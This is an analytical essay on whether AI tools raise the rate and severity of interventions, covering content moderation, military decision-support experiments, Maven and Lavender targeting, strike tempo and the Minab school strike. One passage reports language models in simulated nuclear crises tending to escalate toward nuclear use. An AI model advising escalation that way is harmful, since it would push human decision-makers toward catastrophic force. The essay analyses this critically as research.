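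YouTube's experience in 2020 suggests that milder actions can increase without a matching increase in harsher ones. Removals of individual videos surged, but Tubefilter reports no matching rise in channel removals, so many people evidently lost a video without losing their channel. Removing a video is still fairly severe, though, and even milder options may follow a different pattern.

Meta's education program is a clearer case of substitution. A person who breaks a less serious rule for the first time can complete a short course to erase the strike, a mark against the account that can lead to restrictions. In the first half of 2025, people erased more than two million strikes this way. Nearly half of survey respondents said they hadn't known the rule, so a lesson seems a sensible replacement for a penalty. The program can't directly add interventions because it starts only after Meta has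 penalized someone. But a company may issue first strikes more readily if it knows people can erase them.

Taking down an account is a severe intervention. Bot Mutiny reports that the campaign group Repro Uncensored documented 210 incidents of Meta doing this in 2025 and 657 in the first half of 2026, about six times as many per month. The group may have received more reports as it became better known, and nobody has established how many of the incidents involved AI. Meta denies political bias and says that most of the cases in Brazil, where supporters of President Lula lost accounts during the election, followed court orders or electoral rules. An independent count of suspensions, with the reason for each and the outcome of any appeal, would be more informative.

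Harsher measures can also reduce the number of interventions. TeBlunthuis and colleagues cite a study of wikis that stopped people from editing without an account. Volunteers had fewer edits to revert afterwards, but the wikis also received fewer good contributions.

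## Whether soldiers approve more strikes when an AI recommends them

An army can't undo a strike the way a platform can restore a post it removed by mistake. Even so, armies are adopting decision-support systems, which search intelligence for possible targets and recommend what to do, while a person makes the final decision. American commanders reportedly relied heavily on one of these, the Maven Smart System, in the war against Iran (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026, *What is Human in Judgment?*). Such a system could change how readily a soldier approves a strike on any one target, regardless of how many targets it finds.

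### Two predictions

*The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) points out that legal and ethical scholars often assume soldiers will approve whatever the software recommends, which would be automation bias. Research outside the military gives some reason to expect algorithm aversion instead, because people are often reluctant to rely on machines when the stakes are high. Either error could increase or reduce the number of strikes, depending on what the software recommends.

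| | Software advises a strike | Software advises holding fire |
|---|---|---|
| Automation bias | More strikes | Fewer strikes |
| Algorithm aversion | Fewer strikes | More strikes |

Distrusting a machine can also get people killed. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that output. If the crew had accepted it, they would not have fired.

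The Patriot missile system went wrong in the opposite way in 2003. Failures in its automated tracking and identification contributed to two accidents that killed three people, according to *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023). Crews were used to relying on the automated settings. These accidents show that both errors can end in a wrongful shot, but not which is more common. With systems that mainly propose targets, automation bias (trusting the system too much) would lead to more strikes, and algorithm aversion (trusting it too little) would lead to fewer.

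### Random advice in a simulated drone war

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, tested 558 people, 135 of them students in a laboratory and 423 online. Each participant flew 12 simulated drone missions. On each mission, the participant saw eight aerial photographs for 0.65 seconds each, four with a symbol for enemies and four with a symbol for civilians. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to remember which one it had carried.

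A robot then gave its own opinion. The participant could change their answer before choosing whether to fire a missile. The robot said it could make mistakes, but in fact it agreed or disagreed at random. To make participants take the task seriously, the researchers showed them pictures of children and of the damage from a drone strike. They also told them that letting enemies escape would cost civilian lives, so never firing was not a safe choice.

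| | Laboratory | Online |
|---|---|---|
| First judgments that were correct | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Judgments that were correct after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |
| People changed their judgment when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| People went against their first judgment when deciding whether to fire, after the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |

When the robot agreed, people kept their answer about 98 percent of the time, so the large fall in accuracy applies only to the half of missions where it disagreed. Across all missions, accuracy fell to roughly 63 percent in the laboratory and 53 percent online.

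Participants gave the robot's worthless advice too much weight, but they had little chance of finding out that it was worthless, because nobody told them whether their answers were right. The number of disagreements did little to reveal it either. The robot disagreed with them on 6 of 12 missions, and a robot that was right 90 percent of the time would disagree with a person who was right 70 percent of the time on about 4. Participants were also only about 55 percent confident in their first answers, and those who took part online rated the robot as better at the task than themselves. Someone who has half forgotten a symbol may be sensible to defer to a partner who seems competent.

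The experiment is good evidence that people rely heavily on advice they can't check. It doesn't show that they trust machines more than humans, because no participant received advice from a human.

### Advice to fire and advice to hold fire

In Holbrook and colleagues' experiments, advice to hold fire seemed to sway people more than advice to fire. When a participant's first judgment was "enemy", the odds of then deciding against that judgment were 2.1 times as high in the laboratory, and 2.3 times as high online, as when the first judgment was "civilian". (The odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't.)

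The main results don't give separate percentages for the two kinds of advice, but these odds allow a rough estimate. Suppose the robot disagrees with 50 judgments of each kind, and people reverse 62 percent of their first judgments overall.

| First judgment | Robot's advice | People who switch | Missiles fired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enemy (50) | Hold fire | 35 | 15 |
| Civilian (50) | Fire | 27 | 27 |
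| **Total (100)** | | **62** | **42** |

Bad advice can evidently reduce the number of strikes and still kill more civilians. If everyone had acted on their first judgment, they would have fired 50 missiles, and 14 would have hit civilians, since 72 percent of first judgments were correct. With the robot's advice, they fire 42 missiles, 16 percent fewer, but about 24 of them would hit civilians. That estimate falls to about 20 if we account for people being more likely to abandon a wrong judgment than a correct one.

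The robot may not have caused the reduction. Even without advice, a person who thinks the photograph showed an enemy might decide not to fire out of reluctance to kill. The experiments had no group without advice, so they can't separate that reluctance from the robot's influence. Holbrook and colleagues suggest that operators in real situations might resist bad advice to harm someone more than bad advice to hold back. This seems reasonable, though it is a lot to infer from a game.

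### Cadets at West Point

Future army officers seem harder to mislead. In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, judged whether aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's. They had 7 or 10 seconds to look at the shape of the wings and tail. An adviser then gave an opinion, which was right or wrong at random, and the cadets could change their answers. The researchers described the adviser as either an AI or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested or still in testing.

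Kahn and colleagues compared the cadets with 702 people who had done the same task in 2022 as part of Horowitz and Kahn's survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries. To match the cadets, they chose people aged 25 or under who had attended university.

In the easier rounds, where people could check the aircraft against a guide, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 percent of trials (20 of 516). The public did so in 9.0 percent (143 of 1,592). These totals appear to include trials where the AI was right. Among only the trials where it was wrong, the rates are about 8 percent for cadets and 18 percent for the public, which match the predictions of the study's statistical model.

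Those figures probably understate the difference between cadets and the public. Wrong advice contradicts a first answer only if that answer was right, and cadets were right in 77 percent of practice rounds, compared with 52 percent for the public. If they were right equally often in the experiment itself, cadets changed their answers in about 10 percent of the cases where wrong advice contradicted them, and the public in about 35 percent. Both rates are well below the 58 to 67 percent in the drone experiments, where participants couldn't look at the symbol again.

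Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups were prone to algorithm aversion, with cadets failing to follow correct advice in 44.4 percent of trials and the public in 45.1 percent. This finding is much weaker. The cadets' figure amounts to 229 of their 516 trials, but only about half of those trials can have included correct advice, so the cadets would have rejected nearly nine-tenths of it. More likely, the count includes many cadets who had nothing to change because their first answer already matched the advice.

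Cadets changed their answers about as often for an AI adviser (6.5 percent of trials) as for a human one (6.1 percent). The description of the adviser's testing made a larger difference. Cadets changed 8.5 percent of their answers when told the adviser was well tested and 4.6 percent when told it was still in testing. An army that tells its operators a system has passed extensive tests should therefore expect them to follow it more often, including when it is wrong.

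**Does training explain the difference?** Kahn and colleagues think that the cadets' training probably helped, but don't claim to have proved it. The cadets answered three years later than the public, after chatbots had become familiar, and more of them had studied science or engineering. They were also better at the task, so they may have needed advice less. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores and knowledge of AI, which makes these other explanations less likely but doesn't rule them out.

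In the nine-country survey, people who knew the least about AI were slightly averse to its advice, people who knew a little relied on it too much, and this overreliance leveled off among those who knew the most. A short training course could therefore move soldiers from slight aversion to overreliance. However, the survey did not randomly assign anyone to learn about AI, so people who chose to learn a little may have been more trusting to begin with.

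Neither study measured strikes. Mistaking a friendly aircraft for an enemy could cause a strike, while the opposite mistake could prevent one, and the published results don't separate the two kinds of mistake. The cadets' resistance to bad advice should reduce mistakes, but it could either increase or decrease the number of strikes.

### Israeli soldiers and a replica of a real system

*Black Box Warfare* (Shandler, Gross and Shereshevsky, 2026) reports the most relevant experiments. The team rebuilt the interface and functions of a real AI targeting system and, in two experiments, asked 2,015 Israeli military personnel whether to approve a strike. The study's abstract, reproduced in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), reports strong evidence of algorithm aversion. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from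 software, particularly if they expected the strike to harm many civilians. Shereshevsky adds that the team found no evidence of automation bias.

A soldier who modestly distrusts software can behave this way without any special moral objection to machines. With the figures from the earlier example (B = 10, H = 8, c = 2), the threshold for acting is 0.56. If a strike would harm more civilians, raising H to 25, the threshold rises to 27/35, or 0.77. Suppose a soldier thinks a target is 80 percent likely to be real when an officer recommends it and 70 percent likely when software does. The soldier approves both strikes when H is 8 but only the officer's when H is 25, so the same distrust changes the decision only in the harder case.

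Soldiers may also be more reluctant to approve a strike recommended by an AI because an officer who recommended it could share the blame if it went badly, whereas software can't answer to an inquiry. In Kentucky, by contrast, judges may have become more lenient because they could share blame with the state.

When participants received more detailed information, the gap in approval between the officers' recommendations and the machine's disappeared. The study calls this "explainable AI", meaning features that show the user what a recommendation is based on. People usually propose such features as a safeguard, but here they raised approval of the machine's recommendations relative to the officers'.

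Whether the explanations raised the total number of approvals is less clear. Suppose soldiers approve 60 percent of officers' recommendations and 50 percent of a machine's. The gap closes if the machine's rate rises to 60 percent, or if the officers' rate falls to 50 percent because the explanations expose weak evidence. The abstract says that explanations reduced algorithm aversion, which fits the first possibility better. An increase could be justified if the explanations gave soldiers good reasons to believe that a target was real. It would be more worrying if they made weak and strong recommendations look equally convincing, so an army that adds explanations should check whether approvals rise for bad targets as well as good ones.

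*AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) also suggests that officers are wary of AI in lethal decisions. In its survey, senior officers at two American war colleges trusted AI more when it served non-lethal purposes, was more precise and left people some control. The survey measured attitudes, which may differ from what the same officers would do when deciding whether to strike a real target.

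### Decisions with no recommendation at all

The Israeli experiments compared advice from software with advice from people. This is the right comparison for an army that replaces its analysts with software, but it can't show what happens when software recommends a strike that nobody would otherwise have considered. The West Point study included a group that received no advice, but those participants couldn't revise their answers, so the study can't show how often people change their minds without advice.

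*The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts* (Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, 2026) is the closest to a direct test. In this Australian study, 81 trainee officers played a gunner protecting colleagues from a distance. In each of 12 video clips, a person appeared and took out either a weapon or a harmless object, such as a camera or phone. The screen showed a correct AI label, a wrong one or none. The labels had no significant effect on how often participants made the correct decision, which was to shoot people with weapons and spare everyone else.

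The object a man carried mattered far more. In one set of clear clips, the researchers' model estimates a 94 percent chance of a correct decision when a man in military clothing carried a rifle, but only 32 percent when he carried a camera. So participants would have shot the man with the camera about two-thirds of the time. The researchers think the camera's unusual shape misled participants.

They repeated the experiment with blurred video, expecting the labels to matter more when people couldn't see clearly. They again found no significant effect, but only 27 people took part in that round, and the estimates are imprecise. For the man with the rifle, the statistical model predicts 70 percent correct decisions with no label and 87 percent with a wrong one. There is no obvious reason a wrong label would help, so this difference is probably noise, and noise that large could hide a real effect.

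Counting correct decisions could also miss a general increase in shooting. Suppose labels on the screen make participants more willing to fire at everyone, so that they shoot 95 of 100 armed people instead of 85, and 80 of 100 unarmed people instead of 70. They make 115 correct decisions out of 200 either way. The researchers could check for this by reanalyzing the data with shots as the outcome.

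Christopher Whyte's crisis simulations also included a condition without AI, along with one where AI supported the decision-makers and one where it could decide for itself. According to the VCU Wilder School, where Whyte works, when AI was only an aid, the military and policy professionals who took part behaved much as they would in a traditional crisis. When it had authority of its own, they hesitated and asked for more intelligence. This is some evidence against the idea that the mere presence of an AI adviser makes people more aggressive, though managing a crisis is a different task from approving a strike.

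### How far the experiments apply to war

These experiments leave out several features of war, which could bias the results in either direction. Participants knew that nobody would die, which may have made them more willing to fire. But soldiers answering researchers' questions have a reason to look careful, especially in Israel, where AI targeting was already controversial.

Repetition is probably the most important difference. Participants in the drone, West Point and Australian studies made 10 or 12 decisions each, while an operator in a long campaign may make hundreds. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people make more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate system than with one whose accuracy varies. A soldier who distrusts new software at first could, after 200 good recommendations, come to approve them almost automatically and miss a bad one. None of these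 experiments lasted long enough to test this.

A skeptical soldier also needs enough time to find a reason to refuse a strike. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* cites press reports that human checks on Israel's AI-generated targets took less than a minute, although Kahn and colleagues think the first reports of approvals within seconds were probably wrong.

Commanders can also override individual soldiers' caution. If standing orders tell soldiers to accept targets above a certain score, the approval rate depends on the order rather than the soldiers' psychology. Kahn and colleagues note that a military could therefore follow its software too much even if no individual operator had automation bias.

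The evidence so far suggests that soldiers who have time to consider a single unfamiliar recommendation are unlikely to approve it more readily because it comes from a machine. The Israeli experiments are the strongest evidence for this because they are large and used real military personnel, but they are much weaker evidence about a tired reviewer near the end of a shift. A lower approval rate doesn't guarantee fewer strikes, because the software may recommend many more targets.

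### When the advice itself favors escalation

An operator can weigh advice sensibly and still act more often if the adviser tends to recommend action. In 2026 Kenneth Payne of King's College London ran simulated nuclear crises in which language models made the decisions, and they tended to escalate towards using nuclear weapons. According to an article in War on the Rocks, however, games played entirely by language models show how the models behave but provide little evidence about a nuclear conflict under human control.

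That objection is fair if the simulations are treated as forecasts of war, but they are more useful as a warning about the models as advisers. Suppose human advisers would recommend escalation in 40 out of 100 crises and a language model in 80. A leader who accepts half of the recommendations to escalate, whoever makes them, would escalate 20 times with the human advisers and 40 times with the model. An experiment that compared only the leader's approval rates would show no difference.

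## Target generation and the pace of air campaigns

As in the monitoring-room example, a commander can approve a smaller share of proposed strikes and still order more strikes overall if an AI system proposes enough targets. The experiments on single strike decisions could not detect this effect because the researchers decided how many targets each participant saw.

### From sensor data to a target

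The Maven Smart System is the American military's main targeting software. It came out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon founded in 2017, and its main contractor is the data company Palantir. Based on CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from a Washington research institute, a target passes through roughly these steps:

1. Maven combines satellite images, drone video, radar, intercepted communications and other data on one map. Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, fed it from 179 sources in 2024.
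2. Computer-vision models search the images and draw a yellow box around each possible target.
3. An analyst checks the software's label against the other data.
4. The user selects a target, and the software ranks the aircraft or other weapons that could hit it by time, distance and fuel.
5. Someone with the authority to do so orders the strike from the same screen, then watches the result.

In late 2024, Maven gained a language model, Anthropic's Claude. Users can now ask for lists of radar stations or missile batteries ranked by importance, according to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026). After a strike, the system can read the damage reports and produce a new list within minutes.

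Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) places Israel's Gospel and Lavender among systems that draw inferences from data, for example to classify people or objects. Gospel mainly proposes buildings and other sites, while Lavender reportedly rates how likely a person is to belong to an armed group.

Wolf (2025), in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, divides the reported use of Lavender and a related tracking system into three stages. The army first decides what makes someone a lawful target, then whether a particular person qualifies, and finally where that person is. A mistake at any stage can lead the army to kill the wrong people. If the army classifies and locates people correctly 90 percent of the time each, and the errors are independent, a real fighter will be in the expected place in only 81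 percent of strikes.

### Twenty people instead of two thousand

The best-known measure of Maven's effect comes from *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024). In exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to match the performance of a targeting cell of more than 2,000 people from the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

That doesn't mean the software made each person 100 times as productive. The 2003 cell was fighting a real enemy, and other military technology improved over the next 20 years. The 20 people presumably also relied on others to gather the intelligence and maintain the databases.

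Other estimates are lower. One senior targeting officer thought Maven would allow 80 targeting decisions an hour instead of 30, according to Wikipedia's *Project Maven*. Drew Cukor, Project Maven's founding director, said that analysts used to spend 97 percent of their time collecting data and 3 percent analyzing it. Even if software did all the collecting, analysts could do at most about 33 times as much analysis.

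An army can use this gain to cut staff or to find more targets, and only the second adds strikes. The 18th Airborne Corps seems to want both fewer people and more decisions. Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets* reports that the corps aims to help a commander process 1,000 tactical decisions an hour. That is one every 3.6 seconds, though not every tactical decision is a strike.

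### The argument from restraint

International humanitarian law forbids attacks on civilians. It permits attacks on enemy forces but generally doesn't require them. A soldier may spare an enemy out of compassion, and a government may hold back to make peace easier later. Shany and Shereshevsky, in *Autonomous weapons and the significance of choosing not to use force*, call the most harm the law allows the "ceiling" and the harm armies actually do the "floor". They see the gap as an essential part of making war more humane.

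In *Programmed to Obey*, Shany and Shereshevsky (2025) first considered weapons that select and attack targets without a person. They objected that such a weapon might use force to the full extent the law allows, even if it obeyed the law perfectly. They thought this objection generally didn't apply to decision-support systems, because a person could still decline to strike.

One argument about AI decision support is that it lets armies find many more lawful targets. Armies have often used less force than the law allows because they couldn't find every such target. Shereshevsky gives the example of a human-led process that identifies 100 lawful targets in a year and an AI system that produces 50 a day, which would be 18,250 a year, or about 180 times as many. An army could therefore cause far more destruction without breaking the law, even if its officers remained free to refuse any single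 strike.

Shereshevsky describes this as a theoretical argument rather than an empirical finding. It depends on whether finding targets was really what held armies back. The number of targets an army strikes in a day can't exceed any of three limits:

- the number it has found
- the number its aircraft and weapons can reach
- the number its commanders want to hit

Suppose analysts find 5 targets a day, aircraft can hit 40, and commanders want to hit 30. They can strike only 5. If software finds 50 targets a day, strikes rise to 30, the most the commanders want. If the aircraft could hit only 6 a day, the same software would add just one strike a day.

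There is good evidence that analysis was scarce. CSIS reports that American drones in Iraq and Afghanistan sometimes filmed around the clock without anyone reviewing the footage. In 2022 an executive at the satellite company Maxar said one analyst would need 85 years to review the images the company collects in a day.

In Israel, a shortage of analysis apparently limited the supply of targets, though such a shortage doesn't always have that effect. Airwars' *Record pace of strikes in Iran bombing campaign* (2026) reports that, according to the Israeli magazine +972, the air force ran out of targets of military value before October 2023 when it attacked 100 to 200 a day. In Gaza it later struck at more than twice that rate for weeks. This is the best support for the argument, although it comes from one military and from press reports.

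Commanders may not want to hit everything the software finds. The most valuable targets usually come first, so each addition to the list tends to matter less. The law should also permit less civilian harm for targets further down the list, because it forbids harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage. An attack that might kill five civilians could be lawful against a missile battery but unlawful against a minor storehouse. But the rule leaves commanders a lot of discretion. Shany and Shereshevsky therefore suggest presuming that AI-assisted strikes are illegal if the expected civilian harm exceeds a fixed numerical limit. Shereshevsky concedes that this could encourage the defending side to hide its forces among civilians.

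A longer list could also make a campaign less destructive. An army that wants to hit 20 targets and has found only 25 must hit most of them, even if some are beside apartment blocks. If it has found 500, it can pick the 20 farthest from homes. Colorado's child protection teams used risk scores in roughly this way, choosing different families without investigating more of them. But those teams could investigate only a limited number of families, while an army with spare aircraft and a bitter enemy may use the longer list to strike more targets. Shereshevsky leaves open whether armies in such wars would destroy much less without the software.

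### How fast recent campaigns struck

Airwars, a group that tracks civilian harm in war, compared the targets that the American and Israeli militaries said they had hit in recent campaigns.

| Campaign | Targets | Period | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Israel in Lebanon, September 2024 | over 1,600 | first day | over 1,600 |
| US and Israel in Iran, 2026 | about 4,000 | first 100 hours | about 1,000 |
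| Israel in Gaza, October 2023 | 11,000 | 23 days | 478 |
| Israel in Iran, June 2025 | 900 | 12 days | 75 |
| US in Yemen, 2025 | over 1,000 | 52 days | just under 20 |
| US-led coalition against Islamic State, from 2014 | just over 3,000 | first six months | about 17 |

Later in the first week in Lebanon, the rate fell to 280 a day, so the opening of the 2026 Iran campaign was faster over several days. The Iran figure is partly an estimate. The United States announced more than 2,000 targets in four days. Israel announced 500 on the first day, and Airwars assumed that it kept up that rate.

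The pace of American strikes slowed after the first day. CSIS reports that the United States struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, put the total at 5,500 in a March 11 briefing cited by CSET, a Georgetown University research center. Klare reports a White House count of more than 13,000 for the first 38 days. The United States therefore struck about 400 targets a day between the first day and Cooper's briefing, and about 290 a day over the rest of the 38 days. Israel's strikes would be additional.

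### Did AI set the pace?

Human Rights Watch reports that senior officials attribute the campaign's pace largely to AI-enabled targeting, and Cooper said that AI tools can do in seconds what used to take hours or days. RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* more cautiously describes the rate as "seemingly enabled" by AI. The officials know how the system works, but they also have a reason to promote it, since the Pentagon has asked Congress for $2.3 billion for Maven and a related network in the 2027 budget.

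These claims can be checked against earlier campaigns, in which militaries with AI targeting tools did not always strike at a high rate. Israel already had Gospel in June 2025, yet it struck only 75 targets a day in Iran, less than a sixth of its rate in Gaza in 2023. According to Airwars, US Central Command credited Maven with helping to identify targets for strikes in Iraq and Syria in February 2024. A year later, Central Command struck just under 20 targets a day in Yemen, barely more than the coalition struck in its campaign against Islamic State before Project Maven existed.

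AI targeting is clearly not enough to produce a fast campaign, but it could be necessary for one, since an army that wants to hit only 20 targets a day has little use for software that can find hundreds.

The 2026 campaign also differed from the others in ways that could explain much of its pace. The United States and Israel were jointly attacking a large country's air defenses, command posts and arms industry, so they had two air forces and many fixed targets. The Yemen campaign was American and aimed at one armed group. The 900 targets that Israel hit in June 2025 were far from its bases, whereas Gaza and Lebanon border Israel.

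Planners had also prepared much of the work in advance. Officials had developed possible targets in Iran over several years and added hundreds of locations in the weeks before the war, according to Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?*, which draws on The Washington Post. A stockpile of targets would produce a very fast first day of strikes and a slower pace afterwards, as happened in both Iran and Lebanon. AI may have helped build the list, and it may have mattered more in the following weeks, when the military had to assess damage and find new targets.

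Comparisons of pace also depend on what each military counts. One target may take several strikes, and one strike may use several bombs. By the fifth or sixth day in Iran, Israel had announced 2,500 strikes and more than 5,000 bombs, while Airwars estimated about 2,000 targets after four days. A military can also list an air base as one target or list each hangar separately, so software that records every hangar could raise the official target count even if the number of bombs stayed the same.

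These problems make it hard to interpret CSIS's statement that Maven allowed a tenfold increase in first-day targets. The American military said that the first 24 hours in Iran used roughly twice the firepower of the first 24 hours in Iraq in 2003. If the tenfold increase is also relative to Iraq in 2003, each target in Iran received about a fifth as much firepower. More accurate weapons could make that possible, but they would then explain part of the increase in targets.

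AI probably helped the United States and Israel strike faster, particularly after the first days, but nobody has published an estimate of how much. It would help to know whether aircraft regularly sat idle because planners had no approved targets. Faster target generation would have added strikes in that case, but few if approved targets were already waiting for aircraft.

### Twenty seconds for each name

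If software multiplies the number of targets and the number of reviewers stays the same, each target gets less attention. In April 2024, +972 Magazine reported that Israeli officers had sometimes spent about 20 seconds on a person marked by the AI system Lavender before approving a strike, often just to check that the person was a man. It relied on interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers.

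The Israeli military disputes this picture. It says that its information systems are "merely tools for analysts in the target identification process" (quoted in Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare*, 2026) and that analysts must verify each target independently. Kahn and colleagues, who ran the West Point experiment, also doubt the early press reports of such fast approvals.

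Both accounts could be partly true. The 20 seconds may have been a final look after others had checked for longer, or practice may have varied between units and over time. Outsiders can't tell without records of who checked each name and for how long.

The reported scale makes short checks more plausible. According to +972, Lavender marked as many as 37,000 people. If ten officers each worked on the list for ten hours a day and spent 20 seconds on each name, they would finish in about two days. At an hour per name, they would need just over a year. An army that wanted careful checks would need far more reviewers or a much shorter list.

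Such a check would also catch few mistakes. It could spare a woman the software had marked in error, but not a male civil servant with the same name as a fighter. Human Rights Watch argues that an army can't excuse a missed precaution by citing time pressure created by its own choice of software. This argument seems right when the target is a building that will still be there tomorrow. It is harder to apply when an enemy missile crew is about to fire, because the enemy sets that deadline.

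### The school in Minab

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the war, cruise missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. A United Nations fact-finding mission attributed the strike to the United States and counted 157 dead, including 123 children. Other counts range from 168 to at least 175. According to Just Security, the weapon was a Tomahawk fired from a ship.

The school stood fewer than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard and had once been inside the base's perimeter. Air Force Times reports that the school had its own website and that satellite images show a wall between it and the base by 2016. An American analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019 and wrote a note about them. The note never reached commanders because the analyst's software had no link to the official target database, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to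 pick thousands of targets*, which summarizes a Los Angeles Times investigation.

Accounts conflict about AI's role in the Minab strike. In March, officials told The New York Times that human error, rather than new technology, had probably caused the mistake. According to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), people involved in the military's internal review later told Bloomberg that Maven had included the site among its recommended targets for the first day and that some Central Command staff trusted Maven's recommendations too much.

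The Pentagon has confirmed neither version. In July, members of Congress demanded the findings of its investigation (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*), but the Pentagon had not published them by late October.

The two accounts are compatible. People failed to correct an old record, Maven may have passed it on as a recommendation, and people then failed to check it. In that case the error came from the record, which already listed the school as a base, and not from the software. The school might still have been hit without Maven, since a planner working by hand from the same database could have chosen the same site.

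AI can increase the number of mistaken strikes by letting an army strike more targets, even if the error rate stays the same. If 1 percent of a database's entries are out of date, an army that strikes 100 targets from it can expect one such mistake, and an army that strikes 1,000 can expect ten. To keep the number at one, reviewers would have to catch nine of the ten. *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (Opinio Juris, 2026) similarly argues that AI can amplify existing failures.

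The checks at Minab may have been weaker than usual. It is unclear whether anyone did an optional review of the intelligence behind the target. Bloomberg reported that the military's specialists in civilian harm had not assessed the site, and linked this to staff cuts. The military may therefore have had fewer people checking targets when the number of targets surged.

Since the strike, Central Command, the Maven office and Palantir have made dozens of changes to the system, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). It can now flag inconsistent intelligence and help analysts judge whether a building is in civilian use. These changes could prevent some strikes, so the same software may both increase the number of proposed targets and help people reject bad ones. The system still can't correct outdated entries in the official database.

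### Drones and the decision to use force

Before armies used AI to propose targets, critics of armed drones argued that a weapon that keeps its users out of danger makes it easier to choose force. In the threshold model, the danger to one's own soldiers is part of c. Suppose a government is considering an attack on a suspected militant leader, with B = 10 and H = 8. For a ground raid with c = 8, it needs to be at least 89 percent sure (16/18). A drone with c = 1 lowers the threshold to 50 percent (9/18), so the government might strike on evidence that would not have justified a raid.

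Survey experiments give this argument some support. In *Drones and Support for the Use of Force* (2018), Walsh and Schulzke found that Americans were more willing to support an operation with drones than one with ground troops. However, the realistic alternative to a drone is often a piloted aircraft or a cruise missile. Pilots face little danger when the enemy has weak air defenses, and crews face little when they fire Tomahawks from distant ships. Replacing either with a drone would lower c much less than replacing a ground raid would.

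Strawser defends drones in *Moral Predators* (2010), arguing that a state shouldn't expose its soldiers to risks that serve no purpose. The worry that drones make wars easier would also apply to body armor or any other technology that protects soldiers, and few people would want an army to give up body armor for that reason. This is a strong reply to the idea that drones are wrong in themselves, but it leaves open whether governments with drones use force more often.

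Drones may also make some crises less violent. In Lin-Greenberg's *Wargame of Drones* (2022), participants in simulated crises escalated less after losing a drone than after losing a piloted aircraft. Similarly, after Iran shot down an American surveillance drone in June 2019, President Trump called off a retaliatory strike, saying the expected 150 deaths would be disproportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. Governments with drones may therefore start more confrontations but have less reason to escalate them.

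*Computer says, "war"?* (2026) argues that AI systems are already beginning to influence how states decide whether and when to fight. Faster targeting might contribute if leaders who expect to hit 1,000 targets on the first day also expect a short war with few losses. Drone surveys can't test this, because they ask the public about a proposed operation rather than leaders about how they expect a war to go.

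## Measuring and limiting the shift when a tool is introduced

Agencies usually test a tool before buying it, but only a test that includes the operators can show whether the tool changes how often or how hard they act. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) reports that in early testing the Maven Smart System identified tanks correctly 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. In snow its accuracy fell to 30 percent. Those figures don't show how accurate analysts would be after seeing the software's label, or whether they would propose more targets. Their accuracy could fall below 84 percent if they trusted the label too much, or rise above it if people and software make different mistakes.

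Incident logs record what operators did, but they often leave out the cases where nobody acted. Suppose a security team isolates 40 laptops in March and 60 in June, after buying an AI system. If the team had 400 alerts in each month, its action rate rose from 10 to 15 percent. If it had 400 alerts in March and 900 in June, the rate fell from 10 to under 7 percent. The team can't tell which happened from a log that lists only isolated laptops.

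The Senate's version of the 2027 US defense bill would create a repository of failures involving autonomous weapons and military AI. The repository could help engineers fix faults, but it would not cover recommendations that commanders rejected, so nobody could use it to calculate how often commanders approve the AI's recommendations. CSET's proposal that military units appoint an officer to document AI incidents and harms would leave the same gap.

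### Four designs

| Design | What it isolates | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment by shift or team | The total change in interventions, including any change in caseload | Needs many teams |
| Staggered rollout | The same total, separate from trends that affect everyone | No comparison group once every team has the tool |
| Cases just above and below an alert cut-off | The effect of the alert when the evidence is nearly the same | Covers only borderline cases |
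| Identical test cases with and without the tool | The effect on operators' judgment | No real stakes and no change in caseload |

Random assignment works best if the same people work both with and without the tool, or if the people who get it are picked at random. In the City of London Taser trial, shifts were assigned at random, but the officers working them differed. Assigning the tool to whole teams also reduces mixing, which affected most body camera trials because officers without cameras worked beside officers who had them.

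A staggered rollout suits an agency that doesn't want to withhold a tool for long. The agency draws lots to decide which team gets it first, and the teams still waiting serve as the comparison. The analysis can go wrong if the effect grows over time. Say team A gets the tool in January and makes 5 extra interventions that month and 10 in February, while team B gets it in February and makes 5 extra. Both teams' interventions rose by 5 between January and February, so simply comparing the increases would show no effect. Researchers can avoid this by comparing each team only with teams that don't have the tool yet.

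The cut-off design compares cases that score just above the threshold for flagging with cases that score just below it. It takes little extra work because the software already scores every case. Researchers used it to measure how colored marks on Wikipedia edits affect reverts. An agency can use it too if it saves the scores of unflagged cases and what operators did about them, which many systems may not do by default.

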